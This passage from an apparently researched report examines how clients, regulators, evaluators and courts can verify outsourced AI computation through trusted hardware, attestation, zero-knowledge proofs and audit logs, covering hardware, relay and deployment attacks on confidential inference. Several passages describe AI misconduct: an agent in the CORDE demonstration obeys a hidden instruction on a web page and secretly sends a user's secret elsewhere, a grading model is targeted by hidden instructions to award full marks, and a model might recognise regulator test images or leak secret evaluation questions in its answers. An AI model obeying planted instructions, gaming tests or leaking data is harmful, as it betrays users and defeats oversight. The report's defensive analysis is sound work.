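| OpenAI's Private Inference | A small group of test customers | Little beyond OpenAI's descriptions. It promises verifiable isolation to customers. |

None of these services would run the mammogram company's model. The company could rent protected machines and build its own service, as sol pbc did, but it would have to avoid the mistakes described below.

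### Physical attacks

Researchers have been breaking trusted execution environments for years. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists three classes of attack on Intel's SGX in 2019. Manufacturers fixed many of the early flaws with updates, but the attacks published in late 2025 are harder to fix because they exploit how the chips encrypt memory.

In the best-known attack, TEE.fail, researchers placed a device that cost less than $1,000 to build between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. On these chips, the same value stored in the same place always produces the same encrypted data, and the resulting patterns revealed secret keys. A few weeks earlier, two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had defeated TEEs on servers that use an older type of memory.

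The stolen secrets included keys for signing attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine TEE. The researchers also presented an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as their own, so a client needs evidence that the CPU and the graphics processor are in the same machine.

Intel and AMD say they did not design their TEEs to withstand this kind of physical attack. A hospital might accept that limitation if the machines are in a large cloud company's guarded data centre. Flashbots, which develops software for TEEs, argues that physical access hardly matters when a company deploys on a cloud such as Google's, because the company has a contract with the operator and can sue. This is probably right for most hospitals, but they would still have to trust the operator's staff not to tamper with the machines, and one reason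 to use a TEE is to avoid having to trust them.

The hospital also needs to know that its data is going to that data centre. An ordinary attestation report shows that a chip is genuine but not who owns the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that machines also prove which organisation they belong to, so that a client could reject one that belongs to someone else. sol pbc lists this among its own gaps, because its evidence does not show whether a machine belongs to the company or where it is.

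### Connections to the wrong machine

A key stolen from one machine can endanger clients of another. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) defines a *diversion attack* as one in which the attacker controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world. The attacker can redirect a connection meant for a particular provider to the compromised machine. The client receives a valid report for the right software and sends its data. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* found that Intel's protocol for attested connections and a draft internet standard were both vulnerable to this attack.

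In a *relay attack*, the client accepts a genuine report from one machine while its connection ends at another. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven ways of tying the report to the connection during setup and proves that none prevents the attack. The attacker doesn't need physical access, but does need a private key that the software inside the TEE uses for its connections. The attacker could get this key if a bug leaks it or the software generates it badly.

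Meta uses TEEs to summarise WhatsApp users' messages without reading them. Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch and found that the attestation reports contained no timestamp or random number from the user's phone (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). An attacker who briefly broke into one TEE could therefore have saved its report and keys, then used them indefinitely to run a fake server.

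Meta fixed this by putting a random number from each connection into the report. However, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's system among those affected by the attacks on connections. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered the system vulnerable.

They recommend that the machine attest after the two sides have connected, using a secret that only those two sides know. A report relayed from elsewhere would then fail the check. sol pbc's app already requires a second signed statement of this kind. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the findings but rejects headlines that called confidential computing broken, because only one way of tying attestation to a connection needs replacing. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, but it is right that a better protocol would fix the relay attack.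 Diversion is harder to rule out as long as attackers can extract keys from genuine chips.

### Flaws in the software

Most of the other problems in WhatsApp's system involved data that the measurement left out. Trail of Bits found that the system loaded some settings after the processor had taken the measurement, so a malicious employee could have used them to run code that copied messages, and the attestation report would still have looked normal. The software also accepted an unmeasured description of the machine's hardware, which could have given a fake device access to protected memory.

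The audit found 28 issues, eight of them serious. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly. The other eight were all minor, and Meta explained why it left them unfixed. Users benefited from a professional audit that many smaller services have never had.

In November 2026, attackers exploited flaws at two of those smaller services, Phala and NEAR AI. The hardware worked as designed in both cases. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the server at Phala lacked its full protections because it was running in developer mode. The attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. An outside developer had already reported a similar problem with software left in this mode.

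At NEAR AI, the flaw was in the protected software. NEAR served its models with SGLang, a widely used open-source program. One of SGLang's administrative functions was supposed to require a password, but NEAR had never set one. A bug in NEAR's software let outside requests reach that function, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker used it to run malicious code. A client that checked the attestation would have found the expected program, because the flaw was in the program NEAR had approved.

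Teemoon, an outside company that had been reviewing NEAR's releases, nearly prevented this. It reported the missing password in August but didn't notice that the function could run code or that outsiders could reach it.

Four volunteer reviews missed a different flaw at Venice, which resells private inference from both companies. Venice encrypts prompts all the way to the TEE, but the key for encrypting the answer travels outside that protection, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. An employee or intruder there could have substituted another key and read the answers. Miller had done one of the four reviews himself. Bednar (2026) did two, reported in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, and found other gaps. One server assembled its program each time it started, so the measurement didn't establish exactly what it ran. The attestation also couldn't show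 whether someone had added a remote login key.

### Attestation and the agreed computation

A service can pass attestation without running the computation the client asked for. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, summarises his group's audit of six TEE-based inference systems, which found nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, verification succeeded even though the model was not the expected one, or nobody had checked the generation settings. In others, there was no evidence that the CPU and GPU had taken part in the same inference.

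A provider could exploit the first of these failures by running a smaller model to save money, and the client would still receive valid attestation reports. The method in *Attestable Audit* would detect the substitution if the program hashed the weights it actually used and the client compared that hash with the agreed one.

Privacy is harder to check because the program has to handle the readable prompt. The program can return the right answer and also write the prompt to a log outside the TEE. An auditor might overlook the line of code that does this among hundreds of thousands, or miss a leak that happens only when a request fails. Kang and his collaborators have therefore begun to prove mathematically that certain programs can't leak data in specified ways. The attestation then shows that the program running is the one covered by the proof.

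Verity, one of two systems from the same team, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 0.6 billion weights. The proof shows that the inference is correct, that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the answer returns only through the requesting client's encrypted connection. This rules out leaks between clients. A language model stores intermediate results while it writes, and if the program reused that memory carelessly, something from Alice's medical records could affect the answer to Bob's next question.

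Bastion proves that an existing program, llama2.c, can't create, change or delete files, and can write its output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights arranged like those of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. It doesn't show that the program's answers are correct.

Both proofs rest on stated assumptions, including that the hardware works. They also cover much simpler software than commercial providers use. llama2.c is a short program written largely for teaching, while SGLang has to serve many users at once on several graphics processors. But a provider might not have to prove all its software. A small proved program that controlled every way out of the TEE could limit what a larger, unproved program could leak, though someone would still have to show that the larger program can't bypass the smaller one.

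### What a TEE changes

Attestation shows which program a processor loaded, as long as the hardware is sound and the report comes from the machine that receives the data. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that attestation is not evidence that the program behaves correctly. In the hospital's case, a valid report doesn't show that the program deletes the mammogram or uses the agreed weights, unless someone has verified both from the code.

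Defenders reply that TEEs still narrow what the client has to trust. Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these techniques give stronger guarantees than a policy alone and that outsiders can audit them. Trail of Bits, which was looking for faults, also thinks TEEs can work for private AI. It attributes the problems at WhatsApp to mistakes in building and deploying the system, not to the basic idea.

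The reply is convincing for ordinary commercial risks. If the TEE is well built, the provider's engineers, the operator's administrators and intruders could read the hospital's images only through a flaw in the approved software or physical access to the machine. Outsiders can also check the published code and attestation records for flaws. teemoon could report NEAR's missing password in August only because NEAR had published its configuration. A hospital that relied on an ordinary promise of zero retention would have had nothing comparable to inspect.

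However, the hospital gets this benefit only if its software rejects a machine that fails the checks. Phala's customers were buying protected inference, but their requests reached a server with the protection switched off.

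## Who needs verifiable computation, and what each must check

A patient normally never sees the attestation report for the machine that reads her mammogram, and she cannot stop the upload if something is wrong. She, the hospital and the other parties each want to know different things about the same computation, and most of them have to check it without seeing information that belongs to someone else.

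| Party | Claim it needs to check | Against whom | What it may not see | Evidence that would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The agreed model produced this result, and nobody else read the data | Provider, operator | The weights | Attestation, or proofs for a random sample of results |
| Data subject | The approved model scored her, on correct data | Client, provider | The weights, other people's data | A receipt for her own case that an independent body can check |
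| Model owner | The host runs the real model and can't copy it | Operator, resellers | Clients' data | Attestation before the host gets the key to the weights |
| Provider | Its own past answers were honest | Accusers, its own staff | Clients' data, if it has promised privacy | Commitments from before the accusation |
| Operator | Its staff could not read the data or weights | Accusers, its own staff | Data and weights | Attestation of the machines it rents out |
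| Regulator | The system in use is the one it approved | Manufacturer, user | Patient data it doesn't need | A registered commitment and checks in the field |
| Auditor | The records are complete and unaltered | The audited company's managers | Sometimes weights and personal data | Logs fixed outside the company's control, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Evaluator | The tested model is the one in use, and the developer didn't see the test | Developer | The weights | An attested test program that releases only a score |
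| Court | A disputed result came from a particular model and input | Both litigants | Trade secrets, except under seal | A commitment from before the dispute, and an expert who reruns the model |
| State | Another state's data centres keep to an agreement | That state's government | Weights, data, military queries | Inspections and sampled records, on hardware both sides trust |

Providers and operators need evidence mainly when somebody accuses them. A provider accused of quietly lowering its model's quality last year can't disprove the charge unless it committed to the details at the time. An operator whose client's images have leaked would like to show that its staff could see only encrypted memory.

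A model owner can protect the weights in advance by keeping them encrypted and sending the key only to a machine that attests to running the approved software. A host that alters the software then cannot decrypt the weights.

Since 2017, the US Federal Rules of Evidence have let a party authenticate a copied file by its hash, as long as a qualified person certifies the comparison. If a lender committed to its model by publishing the hash before refusing a loan, an expert could later confirm that the lender had handed over the same model, and then rerun it.

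### Legal duties

None of the main laws on outsourced data and models requires a cryptographic proof or an attestation report. They accept contracts, certificates and audits, and differ mostly in how strongly they push the client to do its own checks.

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a written agreement with any contractor that handles patients' records, and the contractor must report a breach to the hospital within 60 days of discovering it. OpenAI offers such agreements to healthcare customers, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Even a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key must sign one, under guidance the US health department published in 2016. In January 2025 the department proposed that contractors also supply a yearly written analysis by an expert, confirming that they have the required safeguards.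 The analysis would cover the contractor in general, not its work on any particular mammogram.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, lets an organisation use only processors (contractors that handle personal data for it) that provide "sufficient guarantees". An approved certificate can help show that a processor provides them. The contract must allow the client, or an auditor it appoints, to inspect the processor. Security measures must also reflect the state of the art and cost, so regulators may expect confidential inference for sensitive data if it becomes cheap and common.

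DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, goes further. Since January 2025, it has required a bank's contracts for critical functions to give the bank and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the technology supplier. The bank may use the supplier's certificates, or audits it shares with other banks, but it cannot rely on these alone indefinitely. In November 2025, the European supervisors placed 19 suppliers under direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

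In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC, another bank regulator, issued guidance on model risk that told US banks to hold models they bought to the same principles as their own. If the seller kept the code secret, the bank was to ask for the seller's test results and compare the model's outputs with what later happened. The agencies replaced this guidance in April 2026 with a version that leaves out generative AI. Comparing predicted with actual defaults is a sensible test of accuracy, but, like counting missed cancers, it is a slow way to detect a substituted model, because a loan can take years to go bad.

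The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence about individual computations. High-risk systems, which include those scoring people's creditworthiness but not those detecting financial fraud, must log events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the Act doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

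Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that an auditor of a machine-learning system usually works from the developer's own documents, so the developer can choose what to report. A right to inspect the data centre doesn't help much if the inspector can't tell which weights produced a given set of scores.

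### The refused borrower

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her score. She wants to know whether the score came from the model that the bank's auditors approved.

EU law gives her a right to an explanation. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. In the US, a lender has to give her its main reasons for the refusal. She gets no evidence, in the EU or the US, that the explanation matches the computation.

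A zero-knowledge proof could supply this. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose a framework called ZKMLOps, which produces such proofs for auditors and which they apply to financial risk models. The lender proves that it knows secret weights w for which

C(x, w) = y

where x is the application, y is the score, and C is the agreed computation, including a check that w matches the published commitment. For the borrower, this could work as follows:

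1. When the auditors approve the model, the lender publishes a commitment to it.
2. When it scores her, the lender gives her a receipt with the score and a commitment to the data it used.
3. If she objects, the lender produces the proof, and an ombudsman checks it against the receipt and the published commitment.

The receipt prevents the lender from looking afterwards for data that would justify the refusal. She must see the same published commitment as everybody else, or the lender could show the auditors a fair model and use another on her. Scaramuzza and colleagues think full zero-knowledge proofs make most sense for on-demand audits like this one, where the lender has to prove only the disputed cases. Credit models also tend to be small, which reduces the computation each proof needs.

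The proof could be valid even if the refusal was wrong. If somebody typed her income as 24,000 instead of 42,000, the approved model would still have produced the score, so she also needs to see the data. The proof would not cover any separate rule under which the bank may have refused her, such as a minimum time in her job, or show whether the approved model treats women fairly. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore offer the proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still has to judge whether the lender obeyed the law.

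Applicants for research grants may soon be in a similar position. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score proposals. The agency has good reason to hide the model and its scoring rules from applicants, who would otherwise tailor their proposals to the model. The proposed system runs the model in a TEE and produces a signed record for each proposal. The record contains hashes of the original file and the cleaned-up text, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the result. The clean-up removes hidden text, such as white-on-white instructions telling the model to award full marks, and the system records what it found.

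The record goes to an auditor, while the applicant gets a report of her scores and can appeal. The clean-up happens outside the TEE, where an insider could remove a paragraph. An auditor with the original file could detect this by repeating the clean-up and comparing hashes, but the applicant could not, so she relies on someone else to check.

### The regulator and the cleared device

The FDA clears a medical device based on tests of a particular version. The manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already approved a plan for such changes. A regulator checking whether a hospital is using a cleared version must therefore compare the hospital's version with a list of permitted versions, which may grow every few months.

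Testing a demonstration copy would not be enough, because a model on the provider's own servers could recognise a regulator's test images and perform better on them than in ordinary use. Scaramuzza and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars recognised an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it.

The regulator could instead register a hash of each permitted version, covering the weights, the image preparation and the range of allowed thresholds. Each score would come with an attestation report that includes the hash of the version used, and the hospital would keep these reports. The regulator would then need to check only a random sample of hospitals. If a tenth of them were using an unregistered version, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one.

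A regulator needs zero-knowledge proofs less than the borrower does, because it can often demand the information they would hide. Under the EU AI Act, for example, authorities can see a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, in limited circumstances, its source code. With the registered weights and a sample of images, a regulator could recompute the scores. It would also have to monitor the model's results in use, since even a registered model can perform worse when a hospital buys a new scanner.

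### The evaluator with a secret test

An outside evaluator might have 200 unpublished questions that measure whether a model would help somebody make a weapon. If the developer sees them, it can train the next model to do well on those questions alone, and the test becomes worthless. But the developer won't give the evaluator the model's weights.

Sending test questions through the model's ordinary interface gives the developer a copy, protected at best by a promise not to retain it. A zero-knowledge proof of the score wouldn't hide the questions from the developer either, so a test run either way can be used only once.

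A TEE suits this case better, since both sides have private data and can agree on a program in advance. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* builds on earlier work that runs safety tests this way. The developer sends encrypted weights and the evaluator sends encrypted questions, each after checking the attestation. The program runs the test and signs the score and a hash of the weights. The evaluator compares that hash with one the public service attests, to rule out a specially prepared model.

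The program should send the developer only the total score. A dishonest developer could train its model to leak the questions by hiding them in its answers, but a score between 0 and 200 carries less than eight bits of information, about as much as one letter of text. A third party should own the machine, because a developer that owns it could attack the hardware.

Evaluators and developers are trying a more conventional approach. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the company's models and safeguards. The protocols cover a secure workspace on OpenAI's site, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Evaluators get deeper access than a sealed test could give them, including conversations with employees. But a workspace on the developer's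 premises protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's.

### Records that insiders can't rewrite

Auditors often have to worry about the people who give them the records. Wang (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditor?*, describes a finance director who deletes a fraud detector's alerts about payments before anyone else sees them. Wang proposes that the company record each payment's fraud score, the five factors that contributed most to it, and every approval on a blockchain, a shared log that no single participant can rewrite. A program on the blockchain would release the money only when all the approvals are recorded.

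Wang simulated a manager who approves five fraudulent payments totalling $50,000 after the model has flagged them all. The manager can override the warnings but can't delete them. On one public blockchain, recording a payment usually cost less than a cent and took three to five seconds.

The fraud model itself runs on an ordinary server, and Wang acknowledges that an attacker who controls the server can produce false scores. The blockchain would then store those scores permanently, so the scheme protects the record of the computation but needs another method to protect the computation's integrity. Wang also presents the approvals and stored explanations as meeting the GDPR's requirements for automated decisions, which seems too generous. A permanent public record of payments by named people would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's right to erasure, although a private blockchain shared with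 the auditors would reduce the problem.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades records by who could have altered them. The grades rise from a system's own account of what it did, to logs that the provider controls, to logs fixed by a commitment that an outsider has witnessed, to records produced inside attested hardware. Even the highest grade doesn't show that a record is complete. In measurements the paper cites, software hashed the contents of thousands of web addresses but stopped reading 74 of them at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so those hashes were correct only for the part it had read.

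The paper also asks how far an auditor can rely on AI that resembles the AI under audit. If each misses a fault with probability p, and their mistakes have correlation ρ, then

Pr[both miss it] = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each system misses p = 20% of faults, both miss 4% of faults when their errors are independent and 12% when ρ is 0.5. If they always fail together, the auditor's AI adds nothing. An auditor that checks a bank's language model with another copy of the same model may be close to that last case.

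### Agreements between governments

States that agreed to limit AI would want to check each other's data centres for compliance without revealing model weights or military queries. Nuclear arms control has a similar problem, and in 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to confirm with neutrons that two warheads are identical without learning their design. For AI, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a hash of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the hashes on a random sample of chips match the declared runs.

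Trusted hardware is weakest when rival states check each other's computations. A government owns the buildings and can afford any physical attack, and it may not trust attestation keys that belong to a company in the rival's country. *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, rated none of its 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Cryptographic proofs don't need a trusted chip, but they cover only the computations that a state declares. Finding undeclared data centres takes other evidence, such as satellite images, power records and customs data.

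### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

The better a provider protects its clients' privacy, the less it can see of what they are doing. This conflict is serious because some misuse is visible only across many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's example of questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack.

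Anthropic initially gave priority to detection. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept all prompts to its most capable models, and their outputs, for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero retention (*Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). OpenAI took the opposite approach in August with Private Safety Processing, the companion to its Private Inference, which gives the company only an alert's category and severity. The system looks for patterns across related requests, while the prompts stay on the customer's own machines or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). A customer who thinks an alert is mistaken can choose to share the evidence and appeal. As an exception required by US law, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and its staff review them.

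Anthropic has since taken a similar approach. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a US financial-sector group spent months telling Anthropic what a large bank would need, including who holds the keys and when a human may look. The resulting system lets customers keep the records used to detect misuse in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. It entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the prompts, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese report that compares the two companies' systems.

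People who worry about misuse can object that these designs leave the evidence with the customer, who may be the one misusing the system. A bank will investigate an alert about a rogue employee, but a criminal gang with a business account will not investigate its own activity. The provider can still close the account, though it may have to decide using only a category and a severity. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says the work of investigation has moved to the customer.

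Privacy advocates have the opposite complaint. Gogia notes that a system must remember something to detect behaviour over time, and he considers such systems feasible but hard to verify. A customer has to trust that the scanner looks for cyberattacks and not, say, mentions of a competitor, and that the "category" doesn't become a summary of the prompt.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a system called CORDE that tries to make such disclosures visible to the user. Before any data leaves its TEE, the software must send the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a log in a separate TEE, and wait for confirmation that the log has stored them. The user can read the log later. She checks the log's identity before sending any data, so the provider can't write its declarations in one log and show her another.

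In a demonstration of CORDE, a user tells an AI agent a secret and later asks it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent does so without telling the user. CORDE doesn't stop the leak, but the log records exactly what was sent and to whom. A second agent inside the TEE can then find the cause and report it to the provider without revealing the secret. On a set of everyday tasks, the declarations slowed the agent by 0.44%.

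CORDE assumes that a provider cares about its reputation and won't do anything that leaves a trace. A provider that didn't care could declare a coded message that the user can't understand. Somebody also has to read the log, and few people will unless software does it for them. Because the log shows users every disclosure, a criminal can also learn from it that the provider has flagged him. For this reason, US banks are not allowed to tell a customer that they have reported her to the authorities as suspicious. One could delay the user's access to such entries, but she would then have to trust whoever decides on the delay.

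Tetali is right that automated scanning inside protected hardware is better than having to choose between reading everything and seeing nothing. But somebody must still decide how much an alert reveals, and more detail usually makes an alert both more useful and more intrusive. Safety and privacy can therefore still conflict, though Tetali rejects the idea that they must trade off at all.

### What regulators could require now

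*Beyond Training*, which Samar Ansari published in September 2026, rates 15 of its 20 mechanisms as available now, meaning only that at least one large provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. They include records of each request's length, checks on customers' identity, limits on where a model runs, and the power to suspend a customer's access. A regulator could require any of these quickly, but most of the monitoring would rely on logs that the provider controls, which is the second-lowest grade of evidence in the scheme above. Some providers already sign their models' reasoning and requests to use tools, but each provider uses these signatures to check its own records.

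Ansari was less optimistic about the mechanisms that would let an outsider verify a computation, expecting attested inference to take two or three years, and zero-knowledge proofs and certificates for individual outputs five to ten. Some of these estimates now look pessimistic. The taxonomy omits Anthropic's 2025 design for confidential inference, though *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that the design came without a working implementation. Since Ansari collected the evidence in May, Cohere has launched a confidential service and OpenAI has started a pilot. Cohere's attestation reports, if they cover each inference, come close to a certificate for each output. FlashProve has also extended proofs far beyond the small models the taxonomy describes.

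A regulator could reasonably ask for attestation in a few high-risk uses now, and for sampled proofs where the model is small, as in credit scoring. It could not yet reasonably ask every provider of large models for either.

### Why the patient sees none of it

The data subject usually has the most to lose but sees almost none of this evidence. The client gets the audit rights and attestation reports because it signs the contract. Even CORDE's log belongs to whoever sent the prompt, so when a doctor pastes a patient's notes into an AI service, the doctor rather than the patient can inspect the disclosures.

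A patient often doesn't know whom to ask. An EU resident can demand the names of the organisations that received her data. In the US, HIPAA entitles a patient to a list of certain disclosures, but not those made for treatment, payment or running the hospital, which cover most outsourced AI. She also can't sue under HIPAA if a contractor breaks the rules. A criminal defendant may be able to learn more, because a judge can order disclosure. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a man accused of robbery details of the face-recognition software that had picked him out.

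There are good reasons to withhold some of the evidence, since an applicant who learned how the model works could game it, and raw logs may contain other people's data. Patients can't reasonably be expected to check cryptographic proofs themselves, but the hospital could give each patient a receipt like the borrower's at almost no cost, and a patients' organisation or regulator could check a sample on everyone's behalf. The hospital has little reason to offer receipts unless required to, since they would mostly serve as evidence against it and its supplier.

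## Does the need for verification follow? The argument and its objections

Receipts, attestation and proofs all cost somebody money, and most hospitals and banks manage without them. The case that they need technical verification rests on five premises:

1. In some medical, financial and security uses, a wrong output or a disclosure does serious harm.
2. The client can't observe the parties that run the computation.
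3. Those parties sometimes break the agreement, make mistakes or leak data.
4. Contracts, certification, reputation and outside tests don't catch or deter enough of this.
5. Technical verification would do better, at a bearable cost.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true of the same use. Someone who wants a hospital to verify its mammogram scores has to defend each premise for that use. They can't combine the fact that mistakes can kill people in military analysis with the facts that cheap resellers swap models and that proofs are affordable for credit scores.

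### Serious harm

In 2020 a blackmailer e-mailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, and threatened to publish their therapy notes unless they paid. He had the records of about 33,000 people. A model's wrong output can do comparable harm, as when it gives a woman with cancer a low risk score.

One objection is that a doctor or analyst usually checks the output. This is true of many products, but nobody can check a five-year risk by eye, and the Swedish screening scheme drops the second reader when the score is low.

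A substitute model also adds only a few errors to those the agreed model already makes. In the earlier example of a hospital with 60 cancers a year, the agreed model misses 12 and the cheaper model misses about four more. But a provider that used the cheaper model for 50 such hospitals would miss about 180 more cancers a year.

### Computing in-house

Relying on a party it can't observe is partly a choice for the client, because it could run the model on its own machines and observe the computation. Models with public weights, often called open-weight models, have made this realistic. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs one of them, Qwen3-235B, on its own premises and inside its records software. Over five months, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations.

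Estimates of the cost vary widely. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar et al., 2025) compared nine open-weight models with commercial services. The hardware cost between $2,000 and $240,000 and took between 0.3 and 69 months to pay for itself. These figures leave out staff and maintenance, and they assume that the machine is busy throughout the working day. One small model on a $2,000 card pays for itself against GPT-5 in about ten weeks if it handles 127 million tokens a month. The paper recommends such models for small firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month. At that rate, the card would take two to three years to pay for itself.

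A hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, paid far more per token. In *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026) put the cost of its 90-billion-weight Llama model at €150 per million tokens, compared with €10 to €15 from a public cloud service. The cost was high mainly because the server produced only 25 tokens a second, whereas Pan and colleagues assumed 190 for a slightly smaller Llama model. Software that handles many requests at once could probably narrow the gap. The total was still not large, at roughly €80,000 over two years, or about €130 a year for each of the 322 registered users. Grünig and colleagues think institutions may accept the extra cost to keep control of patients' data.

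The client also gives up some capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model had a score that the best commercial models had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, which a bank or security agency might prefer to a Chinese one, the gap was 177 days. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in 2026. The gap may be wider in practice, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

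A delay of a few months hardly matters to a hospital that wants its letters summarised, but the strongest open-weight models are too large for a $2,000 graphics card. AMD (2026) tested Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors. Evidence on medical tasks is mixed. ICT&health's *On-premise medical AI nears cloud model performance* reports that a system running inside a hospital came close to a cloud model at diagnosis. But in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, open-weight models did worse than GPT-5.3 Chat at identifying which findings a radiology report rules out.

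A large cloud company probably has better security than most hospitals. In 2024 criminals took data on about 5.6 million people from Ascension, a large American hospital chain, after an employee downloaded a malicious file. Vastaamo, too, kept its patients' records on its own system. Cloud companies also have security failures. In 2023 Chinese hackers read e-mail at 22 organisations through Microsoft's cloud, an intrusion that a US government review board called preventable.

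However, the hospital keeps its mammograms in its own archive even when it sends copies to a provider, so outsourcing gives intruders a second place to steal them from. The cloud company's better security reduces the total risk only if the hospital moves its archive there too.

Running models in-house doesn't stop staff from sending data out. In November 2026 a US healthcare organisation blocked an AI tool after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patients' records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). A good in-house model might make sending data out less tempting.

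Many users of open-weight models still outsource the computation. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that these models' share of traffic through one company's gateway, which passes requests to many hosts, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. So although a large hospital that wants help with paperwork could avoid the problem of unobservable computation, it often won't. The hospital with the mammograms can avoid the problem only if the owner of the secret model agrees to install it on the hospital's machines.

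### Conduct or lack of testing

The best-documented substitutions and prompt thefts happened at cheap resellers and small hosts, but most hospitals and banks buy from large suppliers. Either the large suppliers behave better or outsiders have tested them less.

There are good reasons to expect better conduct from a large supplier than from an anonymous reseller, which can close its website and open another. A large supplier would lose far more from a scandal than it could save by quietly using a smaller model, and many employees would have to keep the secret.

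But large suppliers are also harder to test. Auditors can't use the tests used to catch resellers to check whether the official service for a secret model is serving the advertised model. There seems to be no published audit of this kind for medical-imaging suppliers. Even where tests are possible, the samples are small. If auditors tested 26 randomly chosen services with a perfect test and found no substitution, the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

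The evidence against large suppliers is much stronger for mistakes and leaks. It includes Equifax's wrong credit scores, the Change Healthcare breach and Anthropic's misrouted requests. Anthropic published the details of the misrouting itself, and a company that kept quiet about such a fault would have a better public record.

It is reasonable to believe that large suppliers sometimes make mistakes or leak data, but there is little evidence that they deliberately substitute models. A hospital with a reputable supplier should worry more about bad updates and intruders than about fraud. It could catch many bad updates without cryptography by testing the model on old exams with known scores.

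### The case for contracts and certification

Hospitals already send blood samples to outside laboratories without observing the analysis. In the US, these laboratories must hold a certificate, admit inspectors and, for many tests, analyse samples whose correct results the examiners know. Most British financial firms similarly rely on vendors' assurances and contracts for the AI they buy. A contract can require things that no proof provides, such as repairs, prompt warning of a breach, and compensation for an injured patient.

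Regulators enforce such duties. In 2025 the UK's data-protection regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after attackers entered its systems through an account without multi-factor authentication and took data on 79,404 people. In finance, British regulators fined the bank TSB £48.65 million in 2022 over a failed move to a new computer system. They later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. The risk of a personal fine gives managers a strong reason to ask suppliers difficult questions.

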